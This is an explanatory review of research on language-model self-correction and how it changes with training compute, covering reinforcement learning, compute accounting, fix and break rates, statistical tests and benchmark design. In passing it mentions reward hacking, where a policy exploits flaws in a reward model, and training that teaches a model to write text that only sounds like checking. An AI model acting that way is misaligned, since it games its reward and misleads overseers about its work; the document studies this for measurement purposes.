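# How Self-Correction in Language Models Changes with Training Compute

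## What self-correction is and what counts as training compute

Self-correction is a language model's ability to find and repair mistakes in its own output. In 2023, for example, experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a school word problem about the cost of gift bags. Christina invites 16 people and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model accounted for the absent guests twice, first reducing 16 guests to 12 and then multiplying 12 by 0.75, so it answered 9 bags and $18. When the experimenters asked it to review its answer and find problems, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 only once, got 12 bags, and gave the correct answer of $24.

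The example comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also gives one where checking made the answer worse. The problem is to find how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but after the same request to look for problems, it changed its answer to $37.50. A test of self-correction therefore has to count both the answers that a request to check corrects and those it spoils.

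It is hard to establish whether more training improves self-correction. Training also improves first answers, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and it can teach a model to write text that sounds like checking but doesn't change the answer.

### Where the correction happens

Researchers use "self-correction" for three different situations. The simplest is a second attempt, in which the model gives a complete answer, receives a general request to check it, and answers again, so an experimenter can compare two complete answers. Both examples above are of this kind. The request doesn't indicate whether a mistake exists. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tell the model only that "there might be an error in the solution above."

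A model can also revise inside one chain of reasoning, the working it writes out before it commits to an answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides this reasoning into ordinary solution steps, error-detection steps that mark the previous step as wrong, and fixed steps that replace the wrong step. Because the model can revise without being asked and gives only one final answer, it is less clear what counts as its first attempt. The cause of an improvement is also less clear, since a model that starts over may reach the right answer without locating its mistake. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, addresses this by branching from the same point in the reasoning. It varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it searches independently for other candidate answers.

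Self-correction also includes recovery during a task with many actions, such as booking a trip or moving data between programs. A mistake in such a task changes something outside the model, so the model may have to undo the mistake as well as notice it. *ReflectPO* (2026) measures a step recovery rate, the share of erroneous steps from which the model later recovers, and reports about 19% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the computer workflows of *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which ran to 60 steps or more, high-level mistakes showed no visible sign for a median of 17 steps. A model that is good at second attempts may not be good at recovering during these tasks.

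Self-correction also differs by whether the model receives outside information about whether its answer is right. In intrinsic self-correction, it revises without any. In correction with outside feedback, the information comes from a source such as a person, a search engine or a failed program test. If a test shows that line 12 of a program crashes, the model only has to fix that line. Without the test result, it must first find the error. The distinction is less clear in long tasks because software routinely returns error messages, though the mistakes in *Latent Failure* triggered none.

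Usage also varies for models with special training. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss fine-tuning together with external information in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Kumar and colleagues call correction intrinsic if the model has no answer key when it revises, even if an answer key supplied the rewards in training. Their usage suits a question about training better, because otherwise no model could learn intrinsic self-correction from rewards.

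### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program goes through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or a piece of one) more probable given the tokens before it. No step in this procedure requires the model to correct an error. Some of the text contains corrections, for instance in forum threads, but much of it is finished work from which the writer has already removed the mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining is insufficient for self-correction, because large-scale fine-tuning afterwards improves it so much.

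Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same method to example responses, adjusting the weights to make those responses more probable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model. To teach correction, a developer would instead use examples in which a wrong answer is followed by its correction. The model then learns to imitate those corrections, but the mistakes in the examples may not be the ones it makes itself.

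Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and the score is called the reward. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, one step meant drawing 512 problems, generating 16 answers to each, scoring all 8,192 and updating the weights. Their method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.) If all 16 are wrong, every advantage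 is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL can therefore directly strengthen successful self-correction only if the model already produces it occasionally.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a set of program tests. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Classically, they train it on pairs of responses, raising its score for the one a person preferred. A policy can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards are an attempt to prevent this, but that they suit only tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and code.

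Another guard against exploitation is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, often the model as SFT left it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the problem, y the response, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price. In practice training programs often estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the charge is β · log 2, or about 0.69β.

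*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave out the KL penalty. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model of RL, a policy without this penalty collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. A rare but effective habit of rechecking could disappear this way, although their theorem is about strategies in general and they did not test rechecking.

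### Counting the compute

Training compute is the computation used to change a model's weights, measured most directly by counting arithmetic operations. The European Commission uses such counts to decide which models fall under parts of the EU's AI Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate them. For many large language models, the count is roughly 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The other method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved.

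An operation count doesn't measure how much the model gains from training, since a token of careful proof takes as many operations as a token of junk. The formula 6 · P · D also fits RL badly, because it counts two passes for every token: the forward pass that computes the model's output and the backward pass that works out how to change the weights. An answer that the model generates and the training program then discards needs only forward passes.

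What counts toward total training compute is also partly a matter of convention. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It does not require developers to count evaluations, the training of reward models, or the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. These exclusions may be acceptable for regulation, but in a study of self-correction they could hide the source of an improvement, because a better reward model or teacher also takes compute to train.

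GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, are easier to record, but they don't account for how fast the processors are or how much of the time they sit idle. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper's own longest run also took 100,000 GPU-hours, but on a newer and faster chip, so the two runs did not necessarily do the same amount of arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, some processors generated answers and others updated weights. A schedule that reduced the waiting between the two groups reached a similar performance ceiling in fewer GPU-hours.

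Training steps are the loosest measure because they don't account for the amount of work in each step. Cheng and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per step, while Khatri and colleagues used 768 in their standard setup. Steps also don't convert into GPU-hours at a fixed rate. Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours, while a larger model of a different design took 7,100 steps in about half as many GPU-hours. Answers can also get longer during RL, in which case a later step takes more compute than an earlier one in the same run. Steps are therefore good enough for ordering the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from one run, but a poor basis for comparing two runs.

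Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce answers after training. Each round of revision adds to it. In the procedure Huang and colleagues used, one round took three calls to the model and two rounds took five. The same computation might improve accuracy more if used another way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they had copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another's answers, which gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. A majority vote over nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

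Training compute and inference compute are easy to confound. RL generates many answers, and generating them counts as training compute because they are used to update the weights. If the trained model then writes longer answers, it also uses more inference compute on each problem, so comparing an early checkpoint with a late one without limiting answer length changes both.

### How training became the question

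Early enthusiasm for self-correction centered on prompting alone. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, give feedback on its answer and then revise it, for up to four rounds. Since the weights never change, *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the method purely as a use of inference compute. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but mathematics was an exception. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Gains in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers, so the difficulty lay mainly in noticing mistakes.

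Huang and colleagues then found that other studies reporting large gains on reasoning problems had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 84.3%, but it stopped revising an answer once it was right, so no right answer could be lost. Without access to the correct answers, GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, and GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7%. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 problems, so its first drop was a net loss of eight answers. Still, after two rounds every model they tested was below its starting accuracy on every dataset.

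Weak first prompts accounted for other gains. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but at the feedback step the model was asked which were missing. Revision raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

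Kamoi and colleagues found both faults across the wider literature and attributed much of the conflict between positive and negative results to them. They reported that no major study had shown, in a fair comparison, a model correcting itself on general tasks using its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as producing a list whose items the model can verify one at a time. Models could generally correct an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they had trouble producing that feedback themselves. Fine-tuning on large amounts of data did help, which led researchers to focus more on training than on prompts. Later that year, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, a method that applies RL across two attempts.

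These results come from older models, and the blanket 2023 claim that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested later models without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. Gains on other tasks were mostly smaller, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time. Training may well explain the improvement since 2023, but this comparison cannot establish that because the models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training method.

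A better test follows one model through its training and records three numbers at each checkpoint. First-attempt accuracy, a, is the share of problems the model gets right before any revision. The fix rate, ρ, is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the break rate, δ, is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong. Together they determine the correction gain, Δ = (1 − a)ρ − aδ. As a rises, fewer wrong answers remain, and those are probably harder to fix, so Δ may shrink even if the model checks its work as well as before. The test therefore has to track how a, ρ and δ each change as training compute rises.

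## Measuring whether revision helps

To test whether revision helps, an experimenter grades a model's first and second answers to the same problems. The correction gain Δ is the number of fixes (wrong answers made right) minus the number of breaks (right answers made wrong), divided by the total number of problems.

### Rates and the break-even point

The formula for Δ follows directly from these counts. Of N problems, the model first gets aN right and (1 − a)N wrong, so a fix rate of ρ and a break rate of δ make ρ(1 − a)N fixes and δaN breaks. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

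Δ = (1 − a)ρ − aδ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of results. Revision raises accuracy when (1 − a)ρ is larger than aδ, which rearranges to

a < ρ / (ρ + δ)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. A model that fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones gains from revision as long as its first-attempt accuracy is below 80%. A more accurate model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that the fix rate has to exceed 3 times the break rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

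Other papers use the same arithmetic under different names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call ρ the critique score and 1 − δ the confidence level. Papers also often report fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, not as rates, which causes more serious confusion. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Stav and colleagues report that 8.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers went from right to wrong. Only 11% were right to begin with, so revision broke 77% of the model's right answers.

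Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate how often a model fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones. Reitich reexamined the GPT-4 result of Huang and colleagues, in which one round of revision took the model from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so revision fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. The fix rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

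### A worked example

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems before and after training it with SCoRe, which rewards the model for improving on its first attempt. Their percentages convert into these counts:

| | Base model | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 263 | 300 |
| Fixes | 23 of 237 (ρ = 9.7%) | 29 of 200 (ρ = 14.5%) |
| Breaks | 79 of 263 (δ = 30.0%) | 7 of 300 (δ = 2.3%) |
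| Right after revision | 207 | 322 |
| Δ | −11.2 points | +4.4 points |

The paper's summary of this result mixes the two kinds of percentage. The 14.5% for repaired mistakes is a share of the initially wrong answers, but the figures for broken answers, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, are shares of all 500 problems. Reading 15.8% as a share of the initially correct answers would understate by about half how often the base model broke them.

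SCoRe raised Δ, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second, by 15.6 points. Of those, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The model mostly learned to leave right answers alone, but someone who saw only Δ could easily have concluded that it had learned to find its mistakes.

The break-even point, the first-answer accuracy at which Δ is zero, moved from 24% to 86%. If the trained model's rates stayed fixed while its first answers improved, Δ would shrink from +4.4 points at 60% accuracy to +1.0 at 80%, reach zero at about 86%, and fall to −1.5 at 95%, even though the model revised equally well throughout. Δ alone therefore can't show which of two checkpoints revises better if their first-answer accuracies differ.

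One remedy is to compare both sets of rates at the same accuracy. With the base model's rates and the trained model's first-attempt accuracy of 60%, Δ would have been −14.1 points. The better rates therefore raised Δ by 18.5 points, and the higher first-attempt accuracy lowered it by 2.9. Yang and colleagues propose a single score meant to remove the effect of a. It rearranges to 1/2 + Δ / (2a(1 − a)), which still depends on a when the rates don't change. With the trained rates, the score is 0.59 at 60% accuracy and 0.34 at 95%, so reporting a, ρ and δ separately is safer.

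The 86% is only a rough guide, because the rates depend on which problems the model faces. Reitich measured this in a related procedure, where one model re-solves arithmetic problems after reading another's solution. Rates pooled over all difficulty levels predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points for the original mix of problems, but 7.1 points for problems of a single level. Better models may also be left with harder mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports a fix rate of 16.7% for a model with 94% accuracy and 26.8% for one with 66%.

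### How many problems a test needs

Could 29 fixes against 7 breaks be luck? McNemar's test answers this by ignoring every problem whose grade stayed the same. If revision had no net effect, each changed grade would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out the exact version of the test, which finds the probability of a split at least this uneven. For 36 tosses and a split of 29 to 7, in either direction, it is about 0.0003. There is also an approximation for quick use, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

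χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here it comes to 21² / 36 = 12.25, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. By contrast, one of the fine-tuning methods that Kumar and colleagues compared with SCoRe produced 27 fixes and 18 breaks. Its gain of 1.8 points looks respectable, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven almost a quarter of the time.

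Used this way, McNemar's test checks whether one checkpoint's Δ differs from zero, not whether two checkpoints differ from each other. For that comparison, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the differences on each problem, which removes much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others. This requires results for each problem. The published totals for SCoRe allow only a cruder calculation that treats the two models' results as independent, but it is enough here, because the standard error of the 15.6-point difference is about 2.3 points. The rise in the fix rate, from 23 out of 237 to 29 out of 200, is much less certain, with a p-value of about 0.12 on a standard comparison. The data therefore establish that SCoRe reduced the breaks, but not that it improved the repair of wrong answers.

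Smaller effects need far more problems. Miller also gives a sample-size formula, which for one pair of answers per problem reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / d²

where d is the effect to detect and v is the variance of the change in score per problem. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. After SCoRe, revision changed the grade on 7.2% of problems, so v is about 0.072, and detecting a Δ of one point takes about 5,600 problems. For a model that changes as many grades as the base model did (20.4%), it takes about 16,000. Detecting a one-point difference in Δ between two checkpoints like the trained one would take about 11,000, unless their changes tend to fall on the same problems. With 500 problems, the smallest Δ that a test can reliably detect is about 3.4 points.

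Sampling several answers to each problem reduces the variance of an accuracy estimate, but only up to a limit. In an example where the model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller finds that sampling four answers per problem instead of one halves the variance, and that no number of samples can remove more than two thirds of it. The experimenter has to average the answers for each problem before computing the standard error, because ten answers to each of 500 problems still provide only 500 independent observations.

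High accuracy also makes the fix rate ρ harder to estimate. A checkpoint that gets 95% of 500 problems right leaves only 25 wrong answers to estimate it from. If the true fix rate is 20%, the standard error is 8 percentage points.

### When the grader cannot read the answer

None of these statistics protects against a systematic fault in the grading. The grading program marks a problem wrong if it can't find a final answer in the model's text. Suppose a model works out the right answer but reaches its length limit before stating it, then states it in a shorter second attempt. The program records a fix, although the model may not have revised its answer.

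Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate this effect from real changes of answer. Their main experiment covers 29 combinations of model and test, using four sizes of Qwen3.5 (0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-12B. The tests include mathematics, code and general knowledge. Each model answered, then reviewed its work up to twice without learning whether it was right. The authors split the result into three parts that add up exactly:

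Δ = Δ_content + Δ_recover + Δ_loss

The content part counts fixes minus breaks among problems where the program could read both answers. The two format parts are recover and loss. The recover part counts problems where the program could read only the revised answer and that answer was right. The loss part counts, as a negative number, problems where the first answer was right but the program could not read the revised one.

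On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points from revision, with 0.7 points in the content part and 13.8 in the recover part. About a fifth of its first answers had been unreadable. Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.5 points on the same test, all in the recover part. Across the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format parts combined exceeded the content part by a median of 5.5 points.

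Format can also create an apparent loss. The team's original prompts showed a placeholder where the answer should go, which models sometimes copied literally, and worded the request for a review in a way that led to long rewrites. With those prompts, revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. With a worked example in place of the placeholder, a request for a short review and more room to write, revision appeared to raise the score by 8.0 points. Most of that change was in the format parts, but prompts can affect the content part too. On GSM8K, the same model's content part went from −9.0 to −2.3 points when the prompts changed.

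A model may have made a real correction when its first answer was unreadable and its second was readable and right, so Chen and colleagues ran a further check. They kept the reasoning the models had already written and forced each response to end with an answer the program could read, such as a single option letter. Where many first answers had been unreadable, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content part. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the content part of 0.7. Either some of the unreadable answers had been followed by real corrections, or the forced ending helped the model. The content part is therefore the gain that can be demonstrated from the grades, and the true gain may be somewhat larger.

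By this measure, revision changed few answers in the models with 4 billion parameters or more. The clearest exception was on short factual questions from TriviaQA, where the 4-billion model gained 3.0 points in content. The two smallest models changed more of their answers, and the content part was negative in five of six combinations. The team also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Hy3 appeared to gain 27.5 points on MMLU, the largest gain in the paper, but the content part was exactly zero. Because 49% of its first answers were unreadable, the gain reflects the length limit more than any ability of large models to correct themselves.

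Other experiments probably have the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, with 381 fixes and 44 breaks. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K for the previous version of the model, so a weak first prompt or unreadable first answers could account for much of Zhang's gain. Zhang's procedure also produced a Δ of exactly zero for OLMo-3-7B, which had 533 right answers before and after revision, with no fixes or breaks. The test kept the first answer unless the model explicitly voted to change it, and in 432 cases the model gave no clear vote.

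Answer format is an especially awkward confounder in a study of training because training changes it. A verifiable reward gives no credit for an answer the checker cannot read, so RL is likely to teach a model to state its answers in a readable form, perhaps well before it teaches the model to check them. If early checkpoints often fail to state a first answer and later ones rarely do, the recover part will shrink and Δ will appear to fall. Longer answers late in training could also raise or lower Δ by hitting the length limit. A study can make these effects visible by publishing the share of unreadable answers at both attempts for every checkpoint, along with the three parts of Δ. Totals like those for SCoRe cannot show how many of the base model's 79 breaks were answers that merely became unreadable.

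### What to compare revision with

The instruction to revise, the length limit and the grader have to stay the same across checkpoints. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B yes-or-no questions and compared a neutral request to answer again with one that pressed it to look for errors. The second request raised the fix rate from 29.8% to 62.3% and the break rate from 14.0% to 45.4%. If the wording had changed between two checkpoints, an experimenter could have mistaken these increases for an effect of training.

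Even with everything else held constant, a second attempt can succeed just because the model gets another try. To control for this, the experimenter draws a fresh sample by asking the original question again without showing the model its first answer. Take Miller's example again, in which the model's chance of solving each problem ranges evenly from zero to one. The model gets half the problems right, and a fresh sample turns a third of the wrong answers right and a third of the right answers wrong. Accuracy doesn't change (Δ = 0), yet the fix rate ρ is 33% without any checking. A fix rate is evidence of self-correction only if it exceeds the rate from fresh sampling, or matches it while turning fewer right answers wrong.

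Comparing revisions with fresh attempts can reverse a conclusion about whether revision helps. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, let small Qwen2.5-Coder models retry programs that had failed their tests, up to eight times. Showing the 1.5-billion-parameter model its failed program and the test results raised its success rate from 56.6% to 68.8%, but fresh attempts at the original task raised it to 74.9%. Models shown their failed program wrote nearly the same one again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The disadvantage of showing the failed program almost vanished at 7 billion parameters. This result concerns correction with outside feedback, and because the tests had already identified the failures, retries could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. The same comparison applies to intrinsic self-correction, but there the fresh attempts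 must replace right answers as well as wrong ones.

The fresh-sample comparison works only if the model's output varies. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable next token, so asking again returns the same text. Verma found this before switching to random sampling for the retries. Kumar and colleagues used greedy decoding for the 500-problem results above, so a fair fresh-sample comparison would need random sampling at both attempts.

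The other control tests whether revision is a good use of inference compute. The experimenter uses the same compute to generate independent answers and takes the most common one. The round of revision that slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K took as many calls to the model as a vote over three independent answers. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues found such a vote raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. SCoRe does better by this standard. With 32 answers per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4 points from a vote over independent answers and 10.5 points from 16 answers that the model then revised once each. Matching the number of answers only roughly matches compute, because a model that revises also has to process its first answer. Counting tokens is stricter. For the smallest model in Verma's main experiment, retries with test results took about twice as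 many output tokens as fresh attempts, and retries that began with a written diagnosis took more than five times as many.

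## Choosing the problems and the errors to test on

A fix rate is the share of a set of mistakes that a model corrects, so it can change because the model revises differently or because the mistakes are different. An experimenter comparing checkpoints from a training run can have each one revise its own errors, or can give them all the same injected errors, which the experimenter inserts into the text.

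### Own errors and injected errors

A model's own errors are the ones that matter in use, but they change as the model improves, and the easy ones tend to disappear first. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 100 problems wrong, 80 through arithmetic slips and 20 through misunderstanding the problem. Revision fixes 30% of the slips and 5% of the misunderstandings, so the overall fix rate is 25%. With more training, the model correctly solves 70 of the 80 arithmetic-slip problems at the first attempt. If revision still fixes the same share of each kind of error, it fixes 4 of the remaining 30, and the fix rate falls to 13% even though the model revises as well as before.

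One remedy is to compare two checkpoints only on the problems that both get wrong, though this leaves a smaller and harder set. Another is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) does this for scores meant to detect errors in models that locate objects in images. Such a score can look good just because it is higher on hard items. The paper therefore takes 1,224 cases in which one model was right and another wrong on the same item, and counts how often the wrong model had the higher error score. A score that tracked only shared difficulty would be higher for the wrong model half the time.

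Problems that are too easy distort the results in a different way. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a study of models that correct speech transcripts, 79% of the drafts for one synthetic set were already exactly right. Self-correction had little to repair on that set and lowered accuracy by 2.78 points, while its effect on natural recordings was indistinguishable from zero. A problem set that suits an early checkpoint may become too easy by the end of training, so it should include problems that the last checkpoint still gets wrong.

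Injected errors avoid both difficulties because every checkpoint is given the same wrong text. But experimenters usually insert them into problems the model can solve, so the model may only have to return to a solution it could have found anyway. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning never corrected the mistake.

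The same models rarely did this with their own mistakes. They reached the right answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all the original problems, and on only 7% to 11% of the GSM8K problems where their reasoning had gone wrong. Some of this gap must come from difficulty, since models make their own errors on the problems they find hard.

Injected errors can mislead even when they look like natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions with injected errors, each followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. They tested the models on new injected errors and on natural errors made by copies trained without injected errors. On small sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model flagged 94% of the injected errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication,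 a Gemma-3 model flagged 83% and 20%, respectively, although the program that injected the errors could reproduce 99% of the natural ones exactly. The models had apparently learned to recognize injected errors from something other than the wrong number. A trend measured on injected errors is therefore least trustworthy when the training data contain errors made in a similar way.

A compromise is to save the wrong answers from several checkpoints and have every checkpoint revise all of them. The mistakes are then real and the same for every checkpoint, though a late checkpoint has to revise text it would no longer write.

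### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but not do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), a benchmark since revised, separates these cases by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or in the model's own turn. In the second case, the model continues from the wrong answer as if it had written it. For example, a model that replies that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user's message contains "The answer is 3" may stop without correcting the same sentence in its own turn.

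The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with obvious mistakes, such as the wrong letter after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 wrote one mistake into each solution, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model really made, though not the model under test.

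Tsui measures the difference between the two versions as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 1.9% of cases when the error was in its own turn and in 65.2% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average blind spot over 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5%.

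Adding "Wait" after the wrong text reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without changing any weights. On GSM8K-SC it raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message. The models could therefore correct many of the injected errors but usually didn't without the added word. In a study of training, a later checkpoint may correct more errors only because it has learned to check more often. Tsui found that fine-tuning one model on just 5,306 correction traces removed most of its blind spot.

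As Tsui acknowledges, the two versions differ in where the text appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. The model is expected to reply to a new turn, but it may treat a wrong answer in its own turn as finished. Every item also contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure the break rate. These results would be the same even if "Wait" made models abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

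The ratio also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 0.5% on PRM800K-SC because it solved 48.9% of the problems with the error in its own turn and 49.1% with the error in the user's message. A study of checkpoints should therefore report both accuracies, since the blind spot can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's message.

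Tsui also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on natural errors. When the user's message contained their own uncorrected mistakes, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 9.9% of cases on a set of mathematics errors, compared with 65.2% for the injected errors in GSM8K-SC. Excluding the two hardest sources of problems raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%.

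These percentages are a lower bound on the errors the models were capable of catching, so some ability goes unused on natural errors. But the experiment gives no reason to think these models could have repaired most of their own mistakes. Tsui describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in use.

### When the inserted text is a distraction

Other experiments insert text that leads the model away from the problem. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning that reached a wrong answer to the right question. The main tests covered five DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and code.

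When asked, most of the models could identify rambling or irrelevant text as unhelpful, and larger models were better at this. They did much worse when the same text was inserted at the start of their own reasoning. When the insertion was the first tenth of the reasoning about another question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, even though it was weaker without an insertion. In two other model families, larger models also did no better on this test, or did worse. The team read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 the model had continued with the unrelated topic.

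Prompting the models to think again helped most after wrong reasoning and after complete reasoning about an altered question, where it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

The apparent disadvantage of large models depends on what the experimenter inserts. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, argue that inserting a foreign passage at the start is unrealistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. They took correct reasoning from each of nine models, on problems all nine could solve, and disturbed it at one of five points. The seven kinds of disturbance included a false step, an invented fact and the opening of an unrelated line of thought. The models nearly always recovered, and larger ones generally did so more reliably.

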